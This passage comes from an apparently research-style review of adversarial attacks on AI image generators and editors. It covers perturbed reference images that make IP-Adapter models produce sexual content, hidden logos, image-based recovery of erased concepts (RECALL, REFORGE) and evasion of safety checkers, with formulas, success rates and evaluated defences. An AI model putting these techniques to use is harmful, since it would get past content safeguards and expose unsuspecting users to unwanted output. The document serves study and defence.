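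At least two of the generators were able to draw the content, so inability is unlikely to be the reason in their case. In the main evaluation, LTX-2 produced the harmful content in 91.7 per cent of the attacks and daVinci-MagiHuman in 78.8 per cent of those it could take as input. Most of those attacks explicitly stated or showed the content they were meant to produce, whereas the altered pictures did not reliably call for it. Jiang and colleagues do not report optimizing pictures directly on any of the three generators, so their result concerns transfer and does not show how well a white-box attack would work.

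Some perturbations do carry over between video generators. *LETHE* (2026) describes a protective perturbation optimized on the video generator Wan2.1. It still lowered ISM, a measure of how well the output preserves a person's identity, by about 30 per cent on Stable Video Diffusion and LTX-Video, which have quite different architectures. AdvI2I probably transfers less well because it has to make a model it wasn't optimized on draw one particular thing, whereas a protective perturbation succeeds if the output gets worse in almost any way. This remains a conjecture, because the experiments used different perturbations and mostly different generators.

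### Faint logos in recent commercial editors

An attacker can also avoid the transfer problem by hiding a recognizable image instead of an optimized pattern. Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026), in *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, placed company logos and invented symbols in pictures so faintly that people would not notice them, then edited the pictures with commercial models from Google and OpenAI. The attack requires no access to the editor. In their scenario, a dishonest image-generation service hides a logo in a normal-looking picture, which the user later takes to a trusted editor. Across six logos, the editors redrew the hidden logo visibly in 44.4 per cent of cases on average, although the prompts did not mention it.

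In a closer study with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Sun and colleagues hid a Mercedes-Benz logo in 100 pictures by changing the logo's pixels by 2 of the 255 colour steps. The logo appeared in 45 per cent of the edited pictures when the prompt asked for a car, and in 4 per cent when it asked for a bag. Some of the cars might have carried that logo anyway, but comparing backgrounds partly controls for this. With prompts for cars, the logo appeared much less often when the picture had a textured or colourful background, where the faint mark is harder to pick out. The hidden mark must therefore account for a large part of the 45 per cent.

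The hidden logo depended on a prompt that gave it a suitable place to appear, whereas PReMA's pictures worked about equally well with prompts for flowers, birds and abstract patterns, all unrelated to the target. Sun and colleagues did not try to replace what the user had asked for; the editor carried out the request and added the logo. They also describe these commercial editors as autoregressive models, which produce an image piece by piece, so the findings may not apply to diffusion editors.

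## Altered reference images and the image encoder

An attacker who uses PReMA or AdvI2I needs access to the internals of the whole editing model. An attacker needs access only to the image encoder if the generator uses an IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets it accept a reference image. Chen and colleagues slightly altered ordinary pictures so that their content looked the same but the encoder produced features close to those of an entirely different picture. The generators then produced images resembling that other picture.

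### Why a public encoder is enough

An IP-Adapter passes on only the features its encoder extracts. Two pictures with identical features would therefore lead to identical outputs, given the same prompt and starting noise, no matter how different the pictures looked to a person.

The attacker takes an ordinary picture $x$ and a target picture $x_{\text{target}}$, and looks for an altered copy $x'$ that solves

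$$\min_{x'} \ \text{dist}\big(f(x'), f(x_{\text{target}})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $f$ is the image encoder. Suppose a teapot has the embedding (1, 0) and a bicycle has (0, 1). An altered photograph of the teapot with the embedding (0.2, 0.98) has a cosine of 0.98 with the bicycle and only 0.2 with the teapot. The adapter then passes on what is nearly a description of a bicycle.

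The formula contains neither the prompt nor the denoiser, and the attacker generates no images during the search. One altered picture can therefore work against every generator that uses the same features from the same encoder. Every generator that Chen and colleagues tested uses one of three public versions of CLIP, though some also use separate face-recognition models.

The denoiser carries the encoder's error into the output. *TrustCLIP* (2026), a study of how to prevent people from reconstructing images from their CLIP features, uses IP-Adapter with Stable Diffusion as the reconstruction tool and calls it a "near-optimal decoder for CLIP features". It bases this judgement on the amount of training data rather than on a measurement. The description is still consistent with the attack, because a generator that decodes CLIP features accurately will also reproduce the wrong features that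 the encoder extracts from an altered image.

*Unaligning Everything* left open whether a picture matched to a text embedding would mislead a generator. Chen and colleagues tested this by altering pictures so that their embeddings moved towards that of a single word instead of that of a target picture. At full image weight on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safety checker flagged 93.5 per cent of outputs with the text target and 95.3 per cent with a target picture. On SDXL, the rates were 38.1 and 85.1 per cent. A second detector, which looks for exposed body parts, found far fewer with the text target than with a target picture on both models, and Chen and colleagues describe the figures in the text-target outputs as abstract and badly formed. They suggest that a picture conveys the structure of a body better than a word does. The modality gap may also contribute, but the experiment doesn't separate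 the two explanations.

### An innocent user as the carrier

Chen and colleagues use the term "hijacking attack" for cases where an innocent user downloads a planted picture and submits it to the service. Adversarial prompts are poorly suited to this because the ones the researchers collected from earlier work mostly contained garbled words or openly named the unwanted content. An ordinary user would be unlikely to copy such prompts, or to blame the service for the result. An altered painting avoids both problems, and the attacker can post many copies and could even pay for advertising to bring people to them.

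They tested only the technical half of this scenario; no participants downloaded pictures or judged who was at fault. They support the claim that the public would blame the provider by citing Google's decision in February 2024 to stop its image generator from drawing people after complaints about historically inaccurate pictures. That case shows that users hold providers responsible for odd outputs, but it didn't involve an attacker.

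### Image weight and unsafe outputs

The tests covered twelve combinations of generator, encoder and adapter in three tasks. Five combinations generated pictures from a prompt and a reference painting, six replaced faces through inpainting, and one was a virtual try-on system for clothes. The generators were Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Kolors, a model from the Chinese company Kuaishou. All date from 2024 or earlier.

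For the first task, Chen and colleagues combined each of 20 paintings with 50 prompts, generating 1,000 images per setting. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the target was a sexual picture. The table gives the share of outputs that Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged, with the share for the unaltered paintings in brackets. "Global" is the standard IP-Adapter, which uses a single embedding, and "Plus" is the variant that uses a grid of features from an earlier layer.

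| Generator and adapter | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.75 | Weight 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Global | 21.7% (0.6%) | 86.5% (3.2%) | 94.8% (4.3%) | 95.3% (4.5%) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Plus | 6.6% (0.7%) | 69.8% (4.5%) | 94.8% (6.6%) | 94.6% (7.0%) |
| SDXL, Global | 1.6% (0.1%) | 41.8% (1.2%) | 79.9% (1.7%) | 85.1% (4.7%) |
| SDXL, Plus | 1.1% (0.3%) | 49.6% (1.2%) | 94.7% (2.0%) | 95.8% (3.6%) |
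| Kolors, Plus | 1.1% (0.1%) | 46.6% (0.6%) | 76.0% (3.3%) | 77.0% (3.6%) |

The weight is IP-Adapter's λ, which scales the image's contribution before it is added to the text's. If the text contributes (1, 0) and the image (0, 1), the sum is (1, 0.25) at a weight of 0.25 and (1, 1) at a weight of 1. An altered picture changes the image's vector, and λ scales the wrong vector just as it would the right one. The weight therefore determines how strongly the image influences the output relative to the text, but the error occurs earlier, in the encoder. At a weight of zero, the encoder would still produce the wrong vector, but that vector would not affect the output.

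Tests that fed the target picture directly into the generators support this reading. On SDXL with the Global adapter, the checker flagged 2.4, 63.6, 92.8 and 95.6 per cent of the outputs at the four weights. At 0.25, even an openly sexual picture had almost no effect. The rates for the altered paintings followed the same pattern but were slightly lower. A user who raises the weight to imitate a painting more closely also raises the risk, without any reason to suspect it.

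Unlike the PReMA and AdvI2I experiments, this one has both a small stated limit on the alteration and a rate for unaltered images to compare against. The differences are too large for detector errors to explain. Chen and colleagues found that the safety checker missed between 3.2 and 6.4 per cent of unsafe images and wrongly flagged at most 5.6 per cent of harmless ones. The body-part detector gave lower rates, such as 54.1 per cent for SDXL Global at full weight, partly because it often misses details in poor-quality images. However, the experiment used only one target picture per setting and 20 paintings, so its results are weaker evidence about other targets and pictures than 1,000 outputs might suggest.

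Smaller changes also worked, but less often. At full weight on SDXL Global, the rate fell from 85.1 per cent at 8/255 to 70.7 per cent at 4/255 and 42.0 per cent at 2/255. On Kolors it fell faster, from 77.0 to 43.7 and 20.7 per cent at the same sizes. CLIP was already known to be sensitive to such small changes in image classification, where *Robust CLIP* (2024) describes the ordinary model as "completely non-robust" at 2/255.

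The figures above come from maximizing the cosine similarity between the two sets of features. Minimizing their squared difference instead gave similar results on the Global adapters but cut the rate on Kolors from 77.0 to 31.6 per cent, so a provider who tested Kolors only this way would have underestimated the risk by more than half. CLIP's training compares the directions of features and ignores their lengths, so an adapter learns that features pointing the same way belong to similar pictures. Kolors uses grid features, which CLIP's training does not compare directly, but even there the similarity of two pictures followed the cosine more closely than the squared difference.

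### Faces and clothes

In the face-replacement task, the user supplies a portrait and a second picture containing the face to put into it. Chen and colleagues altered 20 photographs of faces to push the output towards a comic character with a skull-like face. They measured success by ISM, here the cosine similarity between the output face and the target face according to a face-recognition model. On the three adapters that use only CLIP, the unaltered photographs scored 0.05 to 0.07. The altered ones scored 0.61 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.43 on SDXL and 0.29 on Kolors, compared with 0.58, 0.50 and 0.41 when the target picture itself was supplied.

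Three other adapters combine CLIP with a face-recognition model, and attacking only one of the two encoders did not always work. On SDXL, pictures optimized against the face-recognition model scored 0.57, but those optimized against CLIP scored 0.15, barely above the clean value of 0.11. On Kolors, the pictures optimized against CLIP scored slightly higher, at 0.13 against 0.09. This contrast is partly due to the settings, because Chen and colleagues had turned CLIP's share down on the Stable Diffusion and SDXL adapters but left it at the default on Kolors. When both encoders had a substantial role, optimizing against both at once worked better. A second encoder makes the attack harder but doesn't remove the weakness if the attacker can download that encoder too.

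The virtual try-on test comes closest to an everyday product. IDM-VTON takes photographs of a person and a garment and generates an image of the person wearing the garment. Its prompt names only the type of clothing. In a test with 20 garments and 50 people, the safety checker flagged 83.3 per cent of outputs from altered garment photographs and 5.4 per cent from clean ones. The body-part detector found nudity in 56.2 per cent of outputs from altered photographs and 0.2 per cent from clean ones.

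This happened even though IDM-VTON processes the garment's texture in a separate network, GarmentNet, which the attacker could not access. The model therefore still received the correct garment through GarmentNet while the IP-Adapter supplied the wrong overall meaning. Chen and colleagues also report examples of altered pictures working on the public online demonstrations of IDM-VTON and Kolors, so at least some perturbations survived a real upload, but they give no success rate.

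### Fidelity to the reference image

Chen and colleagues argue that the risk grows as generators become more faithful to their reference images. They reason that the attack only makes an altered picture look like the target to the encoder. A generator that cannot reproduce the target when given the target itself will not reproduce it from an altered picture either.

T2I-Adapter-Style, another method for imitating a reference image, was bad at copying pictures like the target. The checker flagged only 12.0 per cent of its outputs from the target picture itself, and 10.6 per cent of those from altered paintings. The alteration still misled the adapter, reducing the similarity between its outputs and the original paintings from 0.74 to about 0.52. SD Image Variation, which copies more faithfully, produced flagged images in 98.3 per cent of cases.

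The Kolors face adapter allows a comparison within one model family. For a normal target face, the inpainting version scored 0.25 when given the target itself and 0.13 when given pictures altered against CLIP. The ordinary text-to-image version, which the adapter was designed for, scored 0.54 and 0.33. The attack was stronger on the version that copied the target better, although the two versions also performed different tasks.

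Fidelity seems to limit how often the attack can succeed, and generators differ in how close the attack comes to that limit. With the paintings at full weight, the target picture led to flagged images in 100 per cent of cases on Kolors and 95.6 per cent on SDXL Global, yet the attack did better on SDXL Global. The argument also depends on the encoder staying the same. A provider could make the encoder harder to mislead, which would improve fidelity to what people see in a picture without necessarily increasing the risk.

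### Defences that stop the output

A provider can check for altered pictures before generating an image. Chen and colleagues compared each picture's embedding with that of the word "Nudity". On Stable Diffusion 1.5 Global, clean paintings had an average similarity of 0.169 and altered ones 0.296. On SDXL Global the averages were closer, at 0.340 and 0.391, but the values within each group varied by only 0.01 to 0.02. A threshold could separate most of the pictures, although Chen and colleagues do not report its error rate. The provider has to name the unwanted concept in advance, and an attacker who knew the threshold could try to stay below it while optimizing the picture.

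Filters can also examine the finished image, but the detectors missed some unsafe outputs, as noted above, and an attacker can look for targets that they miss more often. With one altered picture, the outputs evaded the safety checker of Kolors's commercial web service about 60 per cent of the time.

Concept erasure instead changes the generator to stop it from producing unwanted content. Chen and colleagues tested ESD, which retrains part of the denoiser; SLD, which steers each denoising step away from a concept described in words; and a negative prompt, a standard option for naming things the output should not contain. All three reduced unsafe outputs. The stronger settings of SLD reduced them most but also made the generator follow harmless paintings less closely. With either ESD or the negative prompt, the unsafe rate rose again as the user increased the image weight.

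In further tests, SafeGen, which blurs sexual content, left 95.7 per cent of outputs flagged at full weight. SAFREE, which adjusts the text conditioning, reduced the rate on SDXL from 85.1 to 63.8 per cent. The image input can bring back an erased concept. Even if these methods worked perfectly, the innocent user would not get a picture in the style of the painting, because the features no longer describe the painting and a denoiser trained to avoid nudity cannot recover what the user uploaded.

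### An encoder trained to resist small changes

The remaining approach replaces CLIP's image encoder with one that gives altered and clean pictures similar features. Chen and colleagues used FARE, a training method from *Robust CLIP*. For each training picture $x$, the procedure searches for the small change that does the most damage and adjusts the new encoder to reduce

$$\max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ \lVert f_{\text{new}}(x') - f_{\text{orig}}(x) \rVert^2,$$

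where $f_{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder and stays fixed. Take the teapot with the embedding (1, 0). If an alteration moves it to (0.2, 0.98), the squared distance is 0.64 + 0.96 = 1.60. If training brings the altered picture back to (0.9, 0.2), the distance is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

FARE trains the new encoder to match the original embedding of the clean picture, so other components built for CLIP can in principle use the new encoder without retraining. This distinguishes FARE from TeCoA, an earlier method that trained the encoder on labelled categories. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that TeCoA performed worse on other kinds of image and inside multimodal language models, while FARE kept most of the original performance.

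Chen and colleagues trained CLIP's encoder this way with a budget of 4/255 and put it into existing adapters. The table compares this encoder with two of the erasure methods at full image weight. Similarity is the CLIP score between the output and the clean painting, so a high value in the last column means an innocent user gets roughly the intended style even from an altered copy.

| Defence | Generator and adapter | Altered paintings flagged | Similarity, clean painting | Similarity, altered painting |
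|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen | Stable Diffusion 1.4, Global | 95.7% | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| SAFREE | SDXL, Global | 63.8% | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| FARE | Stable Diffusion 1.5, Plus | 33.8% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| FARE | SDXL, Plus | 26.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |

FARE lowered the flagged share from about 95 per cent to about 30 per cent on both Plus adapters. It was also the only one of these methods that brought the output back towards the painting, though only partly. With FARE at an image weight of 0.25, where the painting has little influence, the similarity was already about 0.55. Measured from that baseline, an altered painting at full weight had roughly half the influence of a clean one.

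The gains were larger for clothes. In the virtual try-on system with FARE, the checker flagged 7.8 per cent of outputs from altered garments and 5.6 per cent from clean ones, so the attack had almost no effect. The outputs from altered garments had a similarity of 0.94 to those the original system produced from clean garments. Some of that similarity is due to the person and the background, which stay the same.

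The new encoder also performs worse in ordinary use. When users replaced faces using clean photographs, the likeness to the requested face fell from 0.41 to 0.29 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.35 to 0.19 on SDXL. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they trained the encoder on ImageNet, which contains few faces. The share of flagged outputs from clean paintings also rose, from 7.0 to 12.5 per cent on one Plus adapter and from 3.6 to 7.3 per cent on the other. They suggest retraining the adapter together with the new encoder, and warn that kinds of alteration not covered in training may still work.

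Cleaning the picture before it reaches the encoder could in principle also restore the user's output. DiffPure, the cleaning method that Zeng and colleagues also tried against AdvI2I, seemed about as effective as FARE at first. It was clearly less effective than FARE once the attack accounted for DiffPure's randomness by averaging over 16 runs.

Chen and colleagues left out JPEG compression because, they argued, an attacker can prepare for it and good results would give false confidence. But compression can undo much of an alteration's effect. *Adapter Shield* (Jia, Miao and colleagues, 2025) aims to protect paintings by altering them so that IP-Adapter's encoder no longer recognizes them. Mild JPEG compression raised the similarity between the original and altered embeddings from about 0.01 to 0.69, even though the alterations had a budget of 21/255 and were optimized under simulated image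 distortions. Jia and colleagues measured this on embeddings, so the effect on generated pictures is less certain.

Keeping the encoder private offers limited protection. Chen and colleagues optimized pictures on one CLIP encoder and tested them on generators that use another, with the perturbation budget raised to 16/255. At most 29.3 per cent of outputs from SDXL and 12.8 per cent from Kolors were flagged. When they optimized the pictures on the robust FARE version of the first encoder, the rates rose to 73.6 and 52.4 per cent. Publishing a robust encoder can therefore help attackers target services that don't use it, even though it can protect those that do.

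### Encoders in newer models

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) extends this kind of training beyond CLIP. It applies the FARE approach to tokenizers, which turn a picture into a sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary and serve as the encoder in some multimodal models. As with CLIP, the aim is to train an encoder that can replace the original without changes to the rest of the system.

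Small perturbations remain a problem for recent commercial models that interpret images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) demonstrates attacks on deployed vision-language models with a perturbation budget of 8/255, in applications that include content moderation and web search. The study covers GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The attacks target written answers, so they do not show what an image generator would draw. They are relevant because image editors such as Qwen-Image-Edit also pass the input picture through a vision-language model.

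Some editors process the input picture with two encoders, which can weaken an attack on only one of them. *Cross-Branch Conflict as a Shield* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied BAGEL, an open model with one encoder for a picture's meaning and another for its appearance. The study applied perturbations of 8/255 to 80 portraits and asked for harmless edits, such as adding a book or a bouquet. VeAttack, which disturbs only the meaning encoder, lowered the edit-completion score by less than two points out of 100 for each of three prompts. PhotoGuard, which disturbs only the appearance encoder, lowered it by 16 to 20 points. A method that disturbed both encoders and made their outputs conflict reduced the score to between 0 and 7.

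Tan and colleagues conclude that either encoder can make up for damage to the other. In the model's internal layers, the disturbance from a single encoder was clear at first and then faded. IDM-VTON also had a second route, but the attack on that model still succeeded. The two attacks had different goals. VeAttack only pushes the features away from the original picture, whereas Chen and colleagues pushed them towards a particular picture that the generator could draw. Nobody in these studies tried a targeted attack like that on BAGEL, so its resistance to hijacking is unknown.

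There is even less evidence on commercial editors. In *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models*, Hill (2026) altered 200 pictures to disturb CLIP and two similar encoders, with a perturbation budget of about 26/255, and asked six systems to reproduce them exactly. FLUX Kontext and Qwen's editor returned pictures close to the clean originals. On photographs, their average distances were 0.069 and 0.062, on a scale where Hill treats anything above 0.25 as a marked departure. OpenAI's gpt-image-1 averaged 0.359, but Hill sent only altered pictures, so the results don't show how much of that distance the perturbation caused.

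The results suggest that a perturbation aimed at CLIP does not necessarily work against an editor that encodes the picture differently. However, the alterations were not optimized towards a target picture, and FLUX Kontext processes its reference image with a latent encoder that Hill's method did not attack. A test comparable to the one on IP-Adapter would optimize pictures towards a chosen target through the encoders these editors use, and would also run the unaltered pictures for comparison.

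## Erased concepts that return through the image input

In Chen and colleagues' tests, concept erasure with ESD became less effective as the image weight rose. Most erasure methods change how the model responds to a concept's name, but an image can convey the concept without the name.

### Erasing the response to a word

Retraining a large model on filtered data is expensive, so developers usually erase a concept by modifying a finished model. ESD fine-tunes the denoiser to steer away from what the concept's name used to produce. UCE and MACE edit the cross-attention layers so that the model treats the name like a more general word, for example treating "weapon" like "tool".

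Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, describe a recent edit of this kind. Let $p$ be the embedding of the erased name, $g$ the embedding of a general term, and $W$ a key or value matrix in cross-attention, which becomes $W'$ after training. The training penalizes the model unless

$$\cos(W'p, Wp) \le m \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\cos(W'p, Wg)}{\cos(Wp, Wg)} \ge 0.4.$$

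The name's key or value must turn away from its old direction by an amount that $m$ controls, but keep at least 40 per cent of its similarity to the general term. If "parachute" starts with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to "object", that similarity must remain at least 0.32.

The erasure changes only the key and value matrices, which an input image doesn't pass through because it enters as part of the latent. The convolutions and self-attention layers that could complete a half-visible parachute stay the same. To protect image quality, Chatthee and colleagues also penalize changes in the model's predictions from pure noise with an empty prompt, so their training preserves some of the model's behaviour without text.

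Other methods depend on the prompt even more directly. The method in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the prompt's embedding with stored descriptions of the concept and suppresses the concept only if one of them is similar enough. A harmless prompt would probably not trigger the suppression, even if the input image showed the concept.

Erasure can reveal which words it targeted. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) compare a model's weights before and after erasure and look for the words whose encodings best explain the changes. Their method identifies the erased concepts in seconds without generating any images.

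### RECALL and the ordinary reference image

In *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (July 2025) tested whether a picture can undo erasure. Their attack, RECALL, needs white-box access to the erased model. It leaves the prompt unchanged, and the prompt usually names the erased concept or something close to it. The attacker blends a reference picture of the concept with noise, then optimizes the mixture until the denoiser responds to it much as it does to the reference.

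Liu and colleagues tested ten erasure methods: ESD, UCE, MACE, FMN, SPM, RECE, AdvUnlearn, DoCo, Receler and ConceptPrune. They used each method to erase nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which gave 40 models. The table shows how often a detector or classifier found the erased concept in the output, averaged over the ten methods. UnlearnDiffAtk, included for comparison, searches for a new text prompt and gives the generator no image.

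| Input to the erased model | Nudity | Van Gogh style | Church | Parachute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 24.3% | 59.6% | 26.4% | 19.0% |
| Ordinary reference image alone | 9.0% | 0.0% | 15.2% | 83.2% |
| Prompt and random-noise image | 10.5% | 26.2% | 13.6% | 15.4% |
| Prompt and ordinary reference image | 27.7% | 37.2% | 34.6% | 69.2% |
| Prompt found by UnlearnDiffAtk | 63.9% | 97.2% | 62.4% | 59.8% |
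| Prompt and optimized image (RECALL) | 80.8% | 97.4% | 73.4% | 97.0% |

Without any attack, a user who asked for a parachute and uploaded an ordinary picture of one got a parachute in 69.2 per cent of cases. Among the other concepts, an ordinary picture raised the rate by only 8 percentage points for churches and 3 for nudity, and lowered it by 22 for Van Gogh's style. On two further sets of nudity prompts, the rate rose from 21.3 to 41.8 per cent and from 2.7 to 5.7 per cent.

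Supplying any image seems to disturb generation, because even random noise lowered the rate for all four concepts. This disturbance helps explain the drop for Van Gogh. The rate was higher with the ordinary reference image than with noise, by 11 points for Van Gogh's style, 17 for nudity, 21 for churches and 54 for parachutes. The reference image's content therefore helped each concept return, but not always enough to outweigh the disturbance.

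Optimizing the picture added another 28 to 60 points. Some of this gain may come from repeated attempts, since RECALL checks for the concept during the search and stops as soon as it appears, while the ordinary picture seems to get one attempt. Giving the ordinary picture as many attempts, each with new starting noise, would show how much of the gain comes from the optimization itself.

For Van Gogh's style, RECALL did no better than UnlearnDiffAtk. The test for this concept was lenient, because an output counted as a success if Van Gogh was among the classifier's ten most likely artists. The average for churches combines success rates from 20 per cent against the most resistant method to 100 per cent against the least. RECALL also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 after UCE had erased the concepts, succeeding 68 to 70 per cent of the time for nudity and 92 to 100 per cent for the other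 concepts. All these models predate 2025.

### REFORGE: an attack without the target's weights

*REFORGE* (Zou, Li and colleagues, March 2026) describes an attack that needs no access to the target model's internals. The attacker turns a reference picture of the erased concept into a rough, stroke-like image, adjusts it with the help of a public model, and submits it with the original prompt. Zou and colleagues allowed each attack ten requests to the target.

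They tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives averages over all six.

| Concept | Prompt alone | Best text-only attack | REFORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 47.7% | 58.6% (Ring-A-Bell) | 66.6% |
| Parachute | 29.3% | 39.3% (MMA-Diffusion) | 70.4% |
| Van Gogh style | 71.2% | 70.2% (MMA-Diffusion) | 75.0% |

REFORGE beat the best text-only attack by 8 points for nudity, 31 for parachutes and 5 for Van Gogh's style. For Van Gogh's style, it beat the plain prompt by less than 4 points, which could be due to chance with 48 prompts per method. Several methods had hardly erased that style, and with UCE and ConceptPrune the plain prompt still produced it every time.

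The clearest result concerns AdvUnlearn, which is trained to resist adversarial prompts but evidently did not resist attacks through the image input. After AdvUnlearn had erased nudity, the plain prompt succeeded in 4.7 per cent of cases and no text-only attack succeeded in more than 2.4 per cent, but REFORGE succeeded in 62.7 per cent. For parachutes, REFORGE succeeded in 57.8 per cent of cases, compared with 6.7 per cent for the best text-only attack.

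MACE resisted REFORGE better for two of the concepts. REFORGE succeeded in 11.1 per cent of cases for parachutes and 14.7 per cent for nudity, where the plain prompt succeeded in 24.0 per cent. For Van Gogh's style, however, both REFORGE and the plain prompt succeeded in 83.3 per cent of cases.

These results are weaker evidence about closed services than the attacker's lack of access to the target model suggests. REFORGE uses the public model's latent encoder to make the altered image's latent resemble the reference image's. Erasure methods normally leave that encoder unchanged, so the attacker's copy probably matched the target's. A service with a different encoder would be harder to attack. Zou and colleagues also compare REFORGE only with text inputs, not with the unaltered stroke image or the reference itself, so readers can't tell how much the optimization contributed.

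### Copying what the picture already shows

Both attacks use pictures derived from an image of the erased concept, so the concept may appear in the output only because it was in the input. A model can preserve the shape of a parachute without having any representation of the concept, and FLUX.1 Kontext can be made to copy almost anything it receives. REFORGE's optimization brings the picture closer to the reference, which makes copying a particularly plausible explanation for its results.

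In Liu and colleagues' tests, using the reference picture alone brought back parachutes in 83.2 per cent of cases but never Van Gogh's style. The parachute result fits well with the model copying the picture. Their algorithm adds noise to the picture up to the last step of the schedule before generation begins. This probably leaves little beyond coarse shapes and colours, so a canopy against the sky might survive but brushstrokes would not.

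The prompt also matters, and its effect depends on the erasure method. With ESD, the parachute prompt alone succeeded in 4 per cent of cases, the ordinary picture alone in 20 per cent and the two together in 94 per cent. If the model were only copying the picture, the rate should have been about the same with and without the prompt. Guidance may account for part of the increase, because it has no effect when the prompt is empty and could make a faint object clearer. With UCE, the picture alone succeeded in 90 per cent of cases, and adding the prompt reduced this to 60 per cent. UCE had changed the meaning of the word "parachute", so the prompt steered the output away from an object that the model could still produce.

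Liu and colleagues checked in several ways whether RECALL was copying its reference image. When they replaced the reference with three others from the internet, RECALL's success rate for churches stayed between 92 and 96 per cent with ESD and between 66 and 72 per cent with UCE. The outputs were more varied than those from the reference image alone and followed the prompts closely, with an average CLIP score of 30.3, compared with 31 to 34 for the original model on the four concepts.

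These controls make it unlikely that the outputs are near-duplicates of one picture. But every reference picture contained the erased concept, so the model could still have copied the concept from it while varying the setting and composition. A stronger control would give the same pictures to a model trained without any images of the concept. If that model produced parachutes just as often, copying would be enough to explain the result.

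The best evidence that the models retain the concepts comes from attacks that supply no picture at generation time. Starting from random noise, UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts restored the concepts in 60 to 97 per cent of cases on average. Another attack, CCE, learns an artificial word from example pictures and then uses only that word's embedding. Its average success rate was between 50 and 77 per cent in Liu and colleagues' tests. CCE is weaker evidence than a prompt made of ordinary tokens because an embedding, although it can't hold a whole picture, can describe a new object as a combination of features the model already knows.

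### Suppressed or removed

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes two ways erasure can work: guidance-based avoidance, where the model can still draw the concept but steers towards something else, and destruction-based removal, where the model becomes less likely to produce the concept. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) suggests that many methods trained on a single keyword tend to work by avoidance. In one of its tests, adding noise during generation made the model produce an erased celebrity again from the same prompt.

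*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared text and image inputs for ten everyday categories, such as airplanes. Before erasure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the requested object in 96.1 per cent of cases. Erasure reduced this to 26.5 per cent with ESD, 18.5 per cent with UCE and 15.0 per cent with Receler. The researchers then used inversion, which runs the denoising process backwards to find the noise that would lead to a given picture. When they generated images from that noise with an empty prompt, the erased object returned in over 90 per cent of cases, except with Receler, which includes adversarial training.

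Some researchers conclude from inversion experiments that erasure disrupts the link between text and image without fully removing the concept. Inversion is weak evidence for this by itself, because it is designed to reconstruct its starting image, and a model might be able to do that without retaining the concept. The experiments do show that erasure offers little protection in editing tools that use inversion.

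*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison because it also reports inversion results for the original model. The paper applies TINA+, an inversion attack that uses no text, to versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Van Gogh's style erased.

| Model | Plain prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 96% | 60% | 76% |
| ESD | 2% | 32% | 8% | 60% |
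| MACE | 4% | 56% | 26% | 72% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 2% | 44% | 68% |
| STEREO | 0% | 0% | 4% | 46% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AdvUnlearn blocked the plain prompt completely, but TINA+ still succeeded almost as often as on the original model. STEREO, which alternates between searching for adversarial prompts and erasing what they recover, lowered TINA+'s success rate to 46 per cent. Copying alone would not explain this drop, because only the model had changed. The retraining may have removed part of the style or made the model worse at reconstructing pictures in general.

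### Erasure that includes pictures

Weng and colleagues propose IRECE, a defence that works during generation. It uses the original model's cross-attention to find where the erased concept is forming and replaces that part of the latent with noise. In the inversion test, this lowered the rate at which erased concepts reappeared by up to 40 per cent. If the rate starts at 90 per cent, even a drop of 40 percentage points leaves the object in half of the outputs. A service using IRECE also has to keep a copy of the original model, which can still generate the concept.

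VisualErase instead trains the model on pairs of pictures. One picture shows the concept, and an edited counterpart keeps the scene but leaves the concept out. If $z_t$ is the noisy latent of the original picture and $z_{\text{ref}}$ the clean latent of its counterpart, the denoiser learns to predict

$$n_{\text{new}} = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t},$$

so that removing the predicted noise leads to the counterpart. Suppose one number in the original latent is 0.8 and its counterpart is 0.2, with $\alpha_t$ = 0.6, $\sigma_t$ = 0.8 and noise of 0.5. The noisy value is 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88. Ordinary training would ask for a prediction of 0.5, which recovers 0.8. VisualErase asks for (0.88 − 0.12) / 0.8 = 0.95, which gives 0.2.

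The model learns this target with both the original prompt and an empty one, so the erasure doesn't depend on the text. A further term keeps its predictions for the counterparts close to those of the original model. Across seven attacks, the highest success rate was 0 per cent for Van Gogh's style, 8 per cent for a celebrity's face and 0.1 per cent for nudity. Ordinary image quality changed little.

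VisualErase therefore holds against the only one of the seven attacks that recovers a concept from a picture without text. The seven do not include RECALL or REFORGE, which optimize the picture itself. The concept may also still be in the model. A model that changes Van Gogh pictures but leaves their realistic counterparts alone must still respond to the difference between them, so VisualErase may make the model avoid the concept, in response to pictures as well as words, without removing it. Fine-tuning the model on a few examples would be a harder test. Weng and colleagues cite earlier work in which this revived erased concepts.

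Xiang and colleagues also found that NudeNet, a common nudity detector, often flags censored or non-explicit pictures, so they used a vision-language model instead. Both RECALL and REFORGE relied on NudeNet, so their nudity rates may be too high. Their results for churches, parachutes and painting styles don't have this problem.

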